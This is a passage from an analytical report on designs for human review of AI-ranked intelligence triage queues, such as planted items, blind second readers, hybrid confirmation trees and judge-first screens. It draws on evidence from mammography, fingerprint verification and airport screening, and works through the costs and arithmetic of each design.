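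This makes it plausible that people learn how common something is from what a system keeps showing them, though it doesn't show what happens when an analyst reads a mixed queue without visible scores. As a side effect, an analyst who regularly sees planted threats might come to expect more threats than there are, even in queues with no planted ones.

### Planted threats

Airport security uses planted items because real threats are so rare. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a fictional weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as though it were real, and the software then reveals that it was fictional and records whether she caught it. The planted images make apparent threats more common and provide a running measure of her vigilance.

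A high detection rate for planted threats doesn't show that planting them helps screeners detect real ones. Screeners may learn what the planted images look like, especially if the images are repeated. A fair test would compare screeners who see many, few or no planted threats, and measure how well they detect threats that none of them has seen before. It would also have to separate the effect of prevalence from that of feedback, because screeners get feedback when a planted image is revealed, which they seldom get from real bags.

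In the invented queue, an agency could replace the 10 lowest-ranked intercepts with 10 from closed cases that experts had confirmed as relevant. The queue would then contain an average of 13.2 new relevant intercepts and 10 old ones, for a prevalence of about 23%. The analyst should miss fewer of the 13.2 if the low-prevalence effect is stronger than the effect of comparing intercepts with each other. If comparison has the stronger effect, the planted examples should make her stricter, since a borderline intercept may look weak beside them. Clear-cut examples would increase that contrast, so an agency that plants items should include difficult ones.

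Qarout and colleagues propose a similar remedy, adding items with known answers to balance the set and check the workers. They also suggest showing a few known relevant documents first, then the unjudged ones in random order. They tested neither idea, although their best results came from the groups that saw relevant documents first. The second version would take less of an agency's time. Three examples at the start of a session take 9 minutes at the analyst's normal pace, and she can be told exactly what they are.

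### How many items to mix in

Replacing an intercept from the end of the top 100 with a low-ranked one reduces the number of relevant intercepts in the queue by an average of 0.073, or about one for every 14 replacements. Mixing makes up for this loss only if the analyst then recognizes enough of the relevant intercepts that remain. If she recognizes 80% of them in the original queue, she finds 11.2. To find as many, she has to recognize 84% after 10 replacements and 89% after 20. After 50, she can't find 11.2 even if she recognizes every relevant intercept, because the queue contains only 10.3. In this example, she can match the original result with at most 38 replacements.

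Roegiest and Cormack's 12-point difference, which came from changing how the whole set was selected, gives a rough idea of whether such gains are realistic. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of items replaced, and the full 12-point gain applied to relevant intercepts, 10 replacements would raise her recognition rate by 1.2 points, well short of the 4 she needs. On the same assumptions, mixing would produce a net gain only for an analyst who recognized fewer than 23% of the relevant intercepts to begin with.

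However, the effect may not be proportional to the number of items added. Ten unmarked additions might be enough to make an analyst stop assuming that everything in the queue matters, and another 40 might have little further effect. The existing studies compared whole selection methods, orders or levels of prevalence, so they don't justify any particular share of low-ranked items. An experiment to test this would have to give different reviewers queues with, say, 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% low-ranked items and compare their verdicts on the items common to all the queues.

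These results are a reason not to replace half of a queue like the invented one. Replacing 10 of 100 loses 0.7 relevant intercepts, and an agency might accept that to check what the model is missing, even if verdicts don't improve. The check would take many queues, because 10 random intercepts from the bottom 900 would include a relevant one in only about one queue out of 15. Adding the 10 instead would keep all 14 relevant intercepts from the top 100, but the analyst would need another 30 minutes to finish.

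## Does a blind second reviewer help?

Unlike the other three designs, blind review adds a second person's verdict. How much this helps depends on how often the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistakes, and on what the agency does when the two disagree.

An agency can choose how much the second reviewer sees and which items she reads:

| Arrangement | Model's score | First analyst's verdict | Items the second reviewer reads |
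|---|---|---|---|
| Open review | Visible | Visible | All |
| Partly blind review | Visible | Hidden | All |
| Blind review | Hidden | Hidden | All |
| Blind tiebreak | Hidden | Hidden | Those on which the first analyst and the model disagree |

In partly blind review, both reviewers can make the same mistake because the same score misled them.

### Second readers in breast cancer screening

England's breast screening program provides a very large comparison of open and blind review. It involved no AI score, so it shows only the effect of a colleague's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centers from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' trial of reading order. Where a woman's two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group decided. For 34.2% of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion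 from the second by showing only the word "Entered".

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% if they could. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, blinding seems to have made no difference. The published totals imply that second readers disagreed about 1.7% of the time either way.

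So a colleague's suspicion swayed the second readers, but an all-clear did not, possibly because about 95% of women receive an all-clear and it adds little information. Most items in a triage queue are similarly irrelevant. If analysts behave like these readers, hiding the first verdict would mainly stop them from copying false alarms, and would do little to help them catch threats that the first analyst dismissed.

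The results after arbitration fit that pattern:

| | Second reader blind | Second reader saw the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Share of all cancers caught, counting those that appeared within three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in cancers found and caught, but not the difference in recalls. However, blinding was not randomized. Most centers used one method for nearly all women, so the centers that blinded their second readers may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09%, against 5.35%), even though they read first and couldn't have been influenced by the second reader's verdict. This gap of 0.26 percentage points is more than half the 0.45-point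 gap between the two groups of second readers. First readers may have been more cautious when a colleague would see their opinion, or the centers may have differed.

Six centers used both blinded and unblinded second review, on 179,573 women in all. Blinding was also associated with 12% lower odds of recall in these centers, so differences between centers are less likely to explain the whole effect.

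A Dutch comparison supports the same conclusion. Diagnostic Imaging's *Prereading of screening mammograms by technologists may not improve interpretation* describes radiologists who either saw or didn't see technologists' earlier assessments. Those who didn't see them recalled 2.1% of women, compared with 2.4% in the other group, and found cancer at almost the same rate (6.5 and 6.4 per 1,000).

### What happens to a disagreement

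Another Dutch study, summarized by Cooper and colleagues, found a larger effect on missed cancers. The program it examined had no arbitration and recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. It caught 83.1% of cancers with blind second readers and 75.5% with open reading, but blind reading also led to more recalls of healthy women (2.6%, against 2.2%). The same team later had a third reader retrospectively decide the disputed cases. The recall rate was then slightly lower with blind reading than with open reading (2.2%, against 2.3%), and the gain in cancers caught was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

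Blinding produces more disagreements, and the rule for handling them determines whether the agency gets more hits or fewer false alarms. For example, the top 100 intercepts in the invented batch include 14 relevant ones. Suppose that each analyst recognizes 80% of relevant intercepts and wrongly escalates 10% of irrelevant ones, and that two analysts' errors are independent.

| Who decides | Relevant intercepts escalated (of 14) | Irrelevant intercepts escalated (of 86) |
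|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Two blind analysts, escalate if either says yes | 13.4 | 16.3 |
| Two blind analysts, escalate only if both say yes | 9.0 | 0.9 |

Requiring two analysts to agree would worsen coverage for an agency that wants to catch threats. Accepting either analyst's judgment that an intercept is relevant finds 2.2 more relevant intercepts but also produces 7.7 more false alarms. Arbitration falls between these two rules.

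Having the second analyst read all 100 items keeps her review blind. Under the either-says-yes rule, she only needs to read the items her colleague dismissed, but if she receives only those, she knows the first verdict on every one.

Second readers find things that first readers miss. *Double reading arbitration improves cancer detection mammograms*, in Diagnostic Imaging, describes an analysis of 7,055 cancers, including 627 (9%) that only the second reader spotted. These tended to be smaller and of lower grade than the rest, so their number overstates the benefit if some would never have caused harm.

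### Calling a second person only when human and model disagree

In a blind tiebreak, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this the hybrid confirmation tree and compare it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

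They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In the four medical datasets, dermatologists judged skin lesions and doctors looked for lesions in colonoscopies. In the other six, people judged the sentiment or honesty of online reviews, tried to spot deepfakes and false headlines, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Pooled across the datasets, the gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

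But nobody in these studies worked in such a tree. Berger and colleagues took existing judgments that people had made without AI, formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case, and calculated what each pair and the AI would have decided together. The people they treated as tiebreakers had judged an ordinary run of cases and did not know their answers would be used to break ties.

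A real tiebreaker who knows the rule knows that every case she receives is disputed. She may take longer over it, look for a trick, or change how much evidence she demands. The first analyst may also relax if she expects the software to catch her mistakes. An agency could disguise the disputed cases by sending the tiebreaker some undisputed ones too, but she would then have more to read.

The tree also uses more labor, between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case, while the advised person works alone. Some of the gain may come from asking a second person at all, and the study has no condition in which two people both see the AI's advice.

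#### Why the tree did better

When the AI was right and people had reached a different answer, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time. In the same kind of conflict, tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, chose the AI's answer 71% of the time without knowing what the AI had answered. In at least the rearrest and deepfake datasets, the advised people had answered once before they saw the advice, so the tree was being compared there with a judge-first design. Their reluctance to revise resembles that of the radiologists and credit raters.

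The same stubbornness helped people when the AI was wrong. They kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

| Accuracy of the tree, in percentage points | Compared with advised people | Compared with unaided people |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +10.4 | +15.91 |
| When the AI was wrong | −11.89 | −17.19 |

The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures, the tree's advantage over advised people disappears if mistakes made when the AI is wrong do about three times as much harm as mistakes made when the AI is right.

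That is a serious weakness for threat work, because someone who learned to write messages that the model ranks low would place them where the tree performs worst. Still, the tree had a higher true positive rate than advised people in all ten datasets, meaning it found a larger share of what reviewers were looking for, and it had a higher true negative rate in half of them.

#### The arithmetic of a tiebreak

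The weakness follows from the voting rule. If people have accuracy $p_H$, the AI has accuracy $p_{AI}$ and all errors are independent, the tree reaches the right verdict in three ways:

$$\text{accuracy} = \underbrace{p_H\,p_{AI}}_{\text{both right}} + \underbrace{p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H}_{\text{AI wrong, both people right}} + \underbrace{(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H}_{\text{first person wrong, others right}}$$

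Take analysts who are right 75% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time:

$$0.75\times0.80 + 0.75\times0.20\times0.75 + 0.25\times0.80\times0.75 = 0.60+0.1125+0.15 = 0.8625$$

The tree is more accurate than either the analyst or the model. The analyst and the model disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 35% of cases, so the agency needs 1.35 human judgments per item on average. If three analysts voted without the model, and the third voted only when the first two differed, they would be right 84.4% of the time and need 2.375 judgments per item on average. An earlier paper on the method, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), reports that the tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a human majority vote in six real datasets.

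When the model is right, the tree fails only if both analysts are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 93.75%. When the model is wrong, both analysts must be right to outvote it, so accuracy drops to 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%. A single unaided analyst would be right 75% of the time on the same items.

#### When the errors aren't independent

An analyst and a model that read the same text are unlikely to make independent errors. Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers settled disputes correctly 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. If errors were independent, the two figures should have been about equal.

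In the table below, the average accuracies are still 75% and 80%, but analysts do worse on the items the model gets wrong. For comparison, the table includes an advised analyst who adopts contradicting advice 34% of the time when it is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong, as people did in the datasets.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided analyst, model wrong | 75% | 60% | 50% |
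| Tree, model wrong | 56% | 36% | 25% |
| Advised analyst, model wrong | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Tree, model right | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Tree, all items | 86.3% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Advised analyst, all items | 78.8% | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| Items that need a tiebreak | 35% | 29% | 25% |
| Items that the first analyst and model both get wrong | 5% | 8% | 10% |

With independent errors, the tree is only 4 points worse than the advised analyst when the model is wrong. In the middle column, it is 12 points worse in those cases but 5 points better overall, which is close to what Berger and colleagues found. Shared errors therefore probably explain much of the tree's weakness in their data.

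In the last two rows, the tree calls for fewer tiebreaks as shared errors increase. Managers could mistake the lower cost and greater agreement for an improvement, but the number of mistakes that no second person sees doubles. An agency can detect this only by also sending some agreed items to a blind reviewer.

The calculation assumes that the two analysts share errors only on items the model gets wrong. If a misleading text also fools both analysts when the model gets it right, a second analyst helps less than the table suggests.

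The screening studies didn't test partly blind review, but the same assumptions allow a rough estimate of its effect. If errors are independent, a second analyst is right 75% of the time when the software hides the score. Seeing the score lowers her accuracy to 60% when the score is wrong and raises it to 83.5% when the score is right. So hiding the score from the second reviewer makes the pair better at catching the model's mistakes but worse at catching the first analyst's.

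#### A tree on a ranked queue

The tree uses a yes or no from the model, but a triage model gives a score. If the agency counted the whole shortlist of 100 as "yes", all of the intercepts that the first analyst dismissed, about 80, would become disputes. If it counts only the top 50 as "yes" and uses the same two analysts as before, 46 intercepts go to a tiebreak. On average, the tree then escalates 12.2 of the 14 relevant intercepts and 8.1 of the 86 irrelevant ones, which is slightly better on both measures than one analyst working alone.

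The improvement occurs only in the top 50, where the tree escalates 9.6 of the 10 relevant intercepts instead of 8. Of the 4 that the model ranked between 51 and 100, the tree escalates 2.6 instead of 3.2. The 6 in the bottom 900 never enter the tree.

#### Who should break the tie

The tree's benefit depends on how accurate the tiebreaker is without AI. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people by this measure. Low performers did 8 points better with the tree than with advice, and high performers did 1.9 points better. With a high-performing tiebreaker, these gains rose to 17 and 5.6 points. With a low-performing one, both groups did worse than with advice, by 1 to 3.3 points. An agency with few senior analysts would therefore do well to save them for the disputed items.

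A skilled tiebreaker isn't available for every task. People were right only 51% of the time at detecting fake hotel reviews, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If errors are independent, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%, far below the AI alone. Berger and colleagues also tested 16 conditions in which the AI explained its verdict to the people it advised. The tree did better than the advised people in 11 conditions, about as well in 2, and worse in 3, all of which involved hotel reviews.

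### Fingerprint verification after the Mayfield error

Fingerprint laboratories have tried to make blind review routine, and the FBI ran into obstacles when it tried. In the 2004 Madrid bombing case, FBI examiners matched a print from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon attorney, who spent 14 days in custody. The FBI withdrew the match after Spanish police identified an Algerian man as the source.

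Three experienced FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert had all declared Mayfield the source of the fingerprint. Under the rules of the time, an examiner could choose who verified the match, and the verifier knew the examiner's identity and conclusion. If the verifier declined to confirm the match, a supervisor could pick another verifier without recording the refusal. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), disagreement was "not an expected response" in that culture.

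It is uncertain whether blind verification would have prevented the error. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that an international panel thought knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. But in its own investigation, published in 2006, the Office found too little evidence that the verification procedure had biased the verifier. Mayfield's print matched the crime-scene print in the position of as many as ten ridge features. A blind verifier would have seen the same resemblance, and a second opinion is least reliable at catching errors that both examiners are likely to make.

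In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners made the opposite mistake, wrongly excluding the true source, in 8.8% of comparisons. The study estimates that an independent second examiner would contradict 81% of those errors and repeat 19%, compared with about 9% if errors were statistically independent. Much of the benefit may come from simply looking again, because examiners who repeated the test months later corrected 70% of their own errors. Casework benefits only if the laboratory checks exclusions, and the FBI routinely required verification only for identifications.

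#### Decoys that proved too much work

After the error, an internal FBI review proposed one blind verification per laboratory report. The verifier would receive a decoy print along with the real one, and up to 10% of these packages would contain difficult pairs that didn't match. The verifier therefore couldn't assume that a colleague had already found a match.

The Inspector General's office pointed out that under this plan the blind verification would come first in each case, so the verifier would know which prints to treat carefully and could relax for the rest. It recommended spreading decoys across a small percentage of all verifications and having someone other than the original examiner choose them. One of its consultants warned that convincing near-matches are rare and might be hard to find.

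According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI promised in 2006 to use decoys in blind verification but never did so routinely. A unit chief worked with several examiners to create realistic decoys and found it difficult and slow. The laboratory also wanted a procedure that wouldn't delay casework. By 2011, it required blind verification mainly in cases where examiners had reached a conclusion about only one print, and for some disputed decisions.

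This rule concentrates effort where a false identification is most dangerous, because no second matching print backs up the first. It covers single exclusions and inconclusive results as well as single identifications. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, including exclusions and inconclusive results keeps verifiers from assuming that every print they receive is a match. These real cases serve the same purpose as decoys, so nobody has to make decoys.

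The laboratory also removes less obvious clues. A supervisor picks the blind verifier from a different team, because someone on the same team might have overheard talk about the case. The verifier receives only one unmarked photograph of the crime-scene print, because extra copies might suggest an identification. She also gets photographs of the known prints instead of images from the search screen, which would reveal that the computer had proposed the match. An agency that sends intercepts to a second analyst has to remove similar clues, such as highlighted phrases, file names and the queue's order.

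Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the original conclusion from a blind package. That is encouraging, but the laboratory could have tested this claim by asking verifiers to write down a guess each time and comparing the guesses with the original conclusions.

#### From disagreement to decision

When an FBI verifier disagrees with the first examiner, the two exchange their work and try to resolve the disagreement. In 2006 the Inspector General worried that one might talk the other into agreeing, and suggested giving disputed prints to new examiners to analyze from scratch. The FBI kept the discussion but now requires a record of every conflict and a new blind verification of any identification that results. The first two examiners lose their independence once they start talking, whereas the tiebreaker in Berger and colleagues' tree hears from neither examiner.

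There is little evidence on how many false identifications the new procedure has caught. Soon after the error, examiners who didn't know the original conclusions rechecked 16 database identifications made from digital images and confirmed all of them. With so few cases, an error rate as high as 17% could still have produced that result. According to a presentation from NIST, the US standards institute, a review of cases with a single print identified through the database also found no false positives. If false identifications are that rare, a laboratory has to blind-verify many prints to catch one.

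Elsewhere, blind review can be limited to very few cases. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a program at the Houston Forensic Science Center that began in November 2015. Managers select one firearms case a month, and the second examiner judges it without seeing the first examiner's conclusion, which she would normally see. One case a month can show whether conclusions change when examiners work blind, but in nearly all other verifications the first examiner's conclusion can still influence the second examiner.

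Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should abandon open verification because a verifier who knows the first examiner's conclusion tends to reinforce errors while appearing to confirm the result independently. They also want far more research on how well blind verification works. The mammography results support their concern that reviewers adopt the verdicts they see, but even there, colleagues who could see the first readers' recalls disagreed with about a third of them. Open review is a weaker check than it appears, but an agency that dropped it without replacing it with blind review would lose those objections too.

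## What do these designs cost, and why are they dropped?

A second reviewer who works blind has to read each item from the beginning, and an agency with a fixed number of analysts must take that time from other items. A judge-first screen requires reviewers to give an extra answer, and interleaving fills part of the queue with items the model would have left out.

### Fewer items in the same time

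In the invented batch, 300 analyst-minutes are enough to read the top 100 intercepts at 3 minutes each, and 14 of those are relevant. If a judge-first screen adds 30 seconds per intercept, because the analyst has to record a first verdict and then reconsider it, she gets through only 85. If a blind colleague instead breaks the tie on 35% of the intercepts, the rate in the earlier example, the two of them cover 74 in the same total time. If two people read every intercept, they cover 50.

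| Procedure | Minutes per intercept | Intercepts covered | Relevant ones among them | Share the reviewers must recognize to match ranked reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked reading | 3 | 100 | 14 | 70% |
| Judge-first | 3.5 | 85 | 12.8 | 77% |
| Tiebreak on 35% | 4.05 | 74 | 11.9 | 82% |
| Two readers for everything | 6 | 50 | 10 | 98% |

The last column assumes that an analyst who reads the ranked list in the ordinary way recognizes 70% of the relevant intercepts she opens, which gives her 9.8. To find as many with another procedure, reviewers need a higher rate:

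$$\text{rate needed} = 70\% \times \frac{14}{\text{relevant intercepts covered}}$$

The 30 seconds are a guess, but they can be roughly checked against data from radiology. Many radiologists use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, cite one study in which reviewing the CAD output lengthened the reading of a mammogram by 19%, close to the 17% assumed here. In another, the time per case rose from 25 to 45 seconds (80%). The extra time was nearly the same in both studies, so a second look lengthens the work by a larger percentage when the first look is quick. If the second look added 20 seconds to each intercept, the analyst would cover 90 and need to recognize 74%.

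Experiments give little reason to expect the 7-point improvement that judge-first needs. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, veterinary radiologists missed about as many findings when they judged first as when they saw the AI's output immediately. Agudo and colleagues found no clear improvement in people's final answers when they judged first.

A high rank should, if anything, help the analyst recognize the relevant intercepts in the top 50, so judging first can mainly help with those ranked lower. Her recognition of those would have to improve by more than 7 points. If she still recognizes 7 of the 10 in the top 50, she has to recognize all of the other 2.8 to reach 9.8. A judge-first screen is therefore unlikely to increase the number of threats she finds in a queue like this one.

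The screen could still save the agency time overall by reducing false alarms. In the X-ray study, the false-alarm rate on cases where the AI was wrong was 5 percentage points lower when people judged first, though the study was too small to establish the difference. If the same drop applied to the 40 irrelevant intercepts in the top 50, the analyst would raise 2 fewer false alarms. Using the screen for those 50 intercepts takes 25 minutes, so it saves time if colleagues spend more than 12.5 minutes following up each false alarm. But the analyst would have to skip the last 8 intercepts on her list, and would find about 0.5 fewer relevant intercepts on average.

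Tiebreaks also take more time than the table suggests. The 35% rate came from an example in which analysts were right 75% of the time and the model 80%. Suppose instead that the agency counts the model's top 50 as "yes", and that each analyst recognizes 70% of relevant intercepts and wrongly escalates 10% of irrelevant ones. The first analyst then dismisses 39 of the top 50, and a colleague has to read all 39. The pair spends 267 of the 300 minutes on the top 50, which leaves time for only 9 or 10 more intercepts. If their errors are independent, they find about 9.5 relevant intercepts, slightly fewer than one analyst would find reading down the list.

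### Reading again or reading further

Double reading does so badly in the table because a second reading of the top 50 replaces a first reading of the next 50. Whether that is a bad exchange depends on what is left to find in each group. If all reviewers are equally good and make independent errors, a second reading finds more relevant items when:

$$\text{prevalence among items already read} \times \text{share missed} > \text{prevalence among the next unread items}$$

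Of the top 50 intercepts, 20% are relevant, and the analyst misses 30% of those on her first reading. The relevant intercepts she overlooked therefore make up 6% of the 50. Among the next 50, 8% are relevant, so she does better to read on than to reread. After 100, she does better to reread, because overlooked relevant intercepts make up 4.2% of what she has read, while only 0.7% of the remaining 900 are relevant.

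An agency that can spare a second analyst for 300 minutes should therefore have him reread the top 100 intercepts. He would find 2.9 of the 4.2 relevant ones that the first analyst missed, compared with about 0.5 if he read the next 100. In practice he would repeat some of her mistakes, but even if he found only a quarter of what she missed, he would find twice as many as by reading further. An agency that can't finish its shortlist would have to leave more of it unread to make time for double reading.

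### Why reviewers dislike the extra step

Reviewers need to accept a design as well as have time for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision to make them think. They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

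Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note when the AI's confidence was low. Others used one of three forcing designs. In the first, a judge-first design, they chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group had no AI.

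| Choice of the ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance (p = .003) but hardly changed overall accuracy, and workers without AI still did far better on questions the AI got wrong. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that workers chose correctly about 72% of the time when they saw correct advice immediately and 67% when a forcing design delayed it. At those rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The three designs' results did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason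 to prefer judging first to a simple delay or a button.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, but they found the task about as difficult as with the other designs, and their average trust and willingness to use the system were not significantly lower. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that workers who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. These correlations may arise because some people trust machines more, whatever the design, and so make more errors by following them.

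The results also varied with "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among workers above the median, overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only workers above the median got significantly better at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. If analysts resemble them, those who benefit most from the designs could also complain the most.

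Analysts might also object that the help comes too late. The veterinary radiologists tended to find the AI less useful when they made their own judgment first, though the difference could be due to chance.

Later research is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373), particularly among people low in need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, summarizes the earlier work as showing that these designs improve decisions but reduce usability. That overstates the benefit, because Buçinca and colleagues found better decisions only where the AI was wrong.

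Researchers have also looked for ways to keep the benefit with less friction. *AI Watchdog* cites one experiment in which people who saw only part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who got no explanation, though people who saw the full solution relied on them even less. Another experiment split data analysis into steps that users could inspect and edit, which made it easier to check and correct the AI's work.

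Explanations alone are less promising. Across five studies with 731 people, they reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. A highlighted phrase might therefore help an analyst with a 50-page document, but would save her little time on an intercept she can read in three minutes.

### Two decades of second looks in radiology

Mammography has the longest institutional record of a judge-first design. In June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection system for screening mammograms. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the system draws the radiologist's attention to suspicious regions after she has completed an initial reading. Second Look, a rival product, printed its marks on a sheet, and its FDA summary also instructs radiologists to review the films in the conventional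 way first. A 2013 approval kept the same sequence, according to *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA file.

Hospitals bought the software despite the required first reading. Schwartz and colleagues cite surveys of the same 400 US mammography sites, in which 90.2% used CAD in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. But these figures don't show whether radiologists did the first reading as instructed. The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (2019) says radiologists generally look at the marks after making their own interpretation, but gives no figure for how many do. A log of when each radiologist opened the marks would provide one.

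Schwartz and colleagues found that, across 1,832 mammograms read by ten radiologists, each additional mark lengthened the reading by 4.35%, or about 13% in total at the average of 2.8 marks. Their only timing data were the intervals between one signed report and the next. Complicated images may attract more marks and also take longer to read, although the analysis adjusted for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's conclusion. The team had expected radiologists to ignore the marks when there were many, because that was their impression of their own work. An agency that asks its analysts how much time a design adds could be misled in the same way.

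The second look also led to more false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found between screening rounds. With CAD, radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. The software had marked 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer. In routine use, the benefit is less clear. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* (2022) cites several studies that found no improvement in accuracy. These studies compare CAD with no CAD, so they don't show whether the required order helped.

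#### The move to concurrent reading

In March 2017, the FDA approved PowerLook Tomo Detection, a concurrent CAD program, meaning that radiologists see its findings from the start. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017), no other concurrent CAD software for mammography existed at the time. The program makes suspicious areas stand out in a flat image that summarizes a three-dimensional scan, and it doesn't print marks or scores.

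The manufacturer, iCAD, had to show that radiologists read faster with the software and that their accuracy was not worse by more than a set margin. Twenty radiologists read 240 cases with and without it, at least four weeks apart. Innolitics' *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software* gives the results. Reading time fell by 29.2%. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a radiologist rates a case with cancer as more suspicious than one without, went from 84.1% to 85.0%, a difference that chance could explain. (The 2019 review first reported the 29.2% as an increase, which Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Correction*, changed to a reduction.)

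A manager would find a saving of that size hard to refuse. An analyst who read 29% faster would finish the top 100 intercepts in 212 minutes instead of 300. But iCAD's study compared concurrent CAD with no CAD. No group read the scans unaided before seeing the software's findings, so the study can't show what radiologists lose when they give up that first unaided reading. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD* reports that an FDA advisory panel recommended testing mammography CAD with both sequential and concurrent reading.

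*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that several studies found concurrent CAD faster than CAD after an unaided reading, with minimally poorer performance. It describes the evidence on lung nodules as limited and inconsistent. A large saving in time could be worth a small loss of accuracy, but a small average loss may hide a larger one in the cases where the software is wrong, which are the cases a judge-first design is supposed to protect.

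Later products show the radiologist more. MammoScreen 2.0, which the FDA cleared in November 2021 according to Innolitics, marks findings and gives each a suspicion score during the reading. But some software still requires the older sequence. The chest X-ray CAD software in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) is certified only as a second opinion, so physicians must read the image unaided first.

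### Why intelligence analysts skip structured techniques

Intelligence agencies also use step-by-step procedures meant to slow judgment down, called structured analytic techniques. Examples include devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the favored conclusion, and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. A 2004 US law requires analysts to use such techniques.

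Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them. One in three said they never used the techniques. Analysts trained in them were more likely to use them (p = .001), as were those who thought them valuable (p = .049). Analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them (p = .74).

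That is evidence against the idea that analysts skip the techniques because they are busy, though a survey of 80 people could miss a modest link. Also, if everyone in an agency is short of time, time pressure may not explain why some analysts there use the techniques and others don't. The link with training is easier to act on, but analysts who already liked the techniques may have sought out the training.

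A later, small survey at a fusion center, where US agencies share information on threats, had a similar result. Coulthart's summary was that analysts considered the techniques useful, "just not for them". People who believe only their colleagues need protection from bias will also see a judge-first screen as a waste of time.

Skepticism about the techniques is reasonable. Coulthart reviewed research on 12 of them and found moderate to strong evidence for three. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* concluded that agencies promote the methods but have made little effort to test whether they improve analysis. RAND's preliminary review found that the few reports based on structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the others. But their conclusions weren't necessarily more accurate, and the analysts who chose the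 techniques may already have been more careful.

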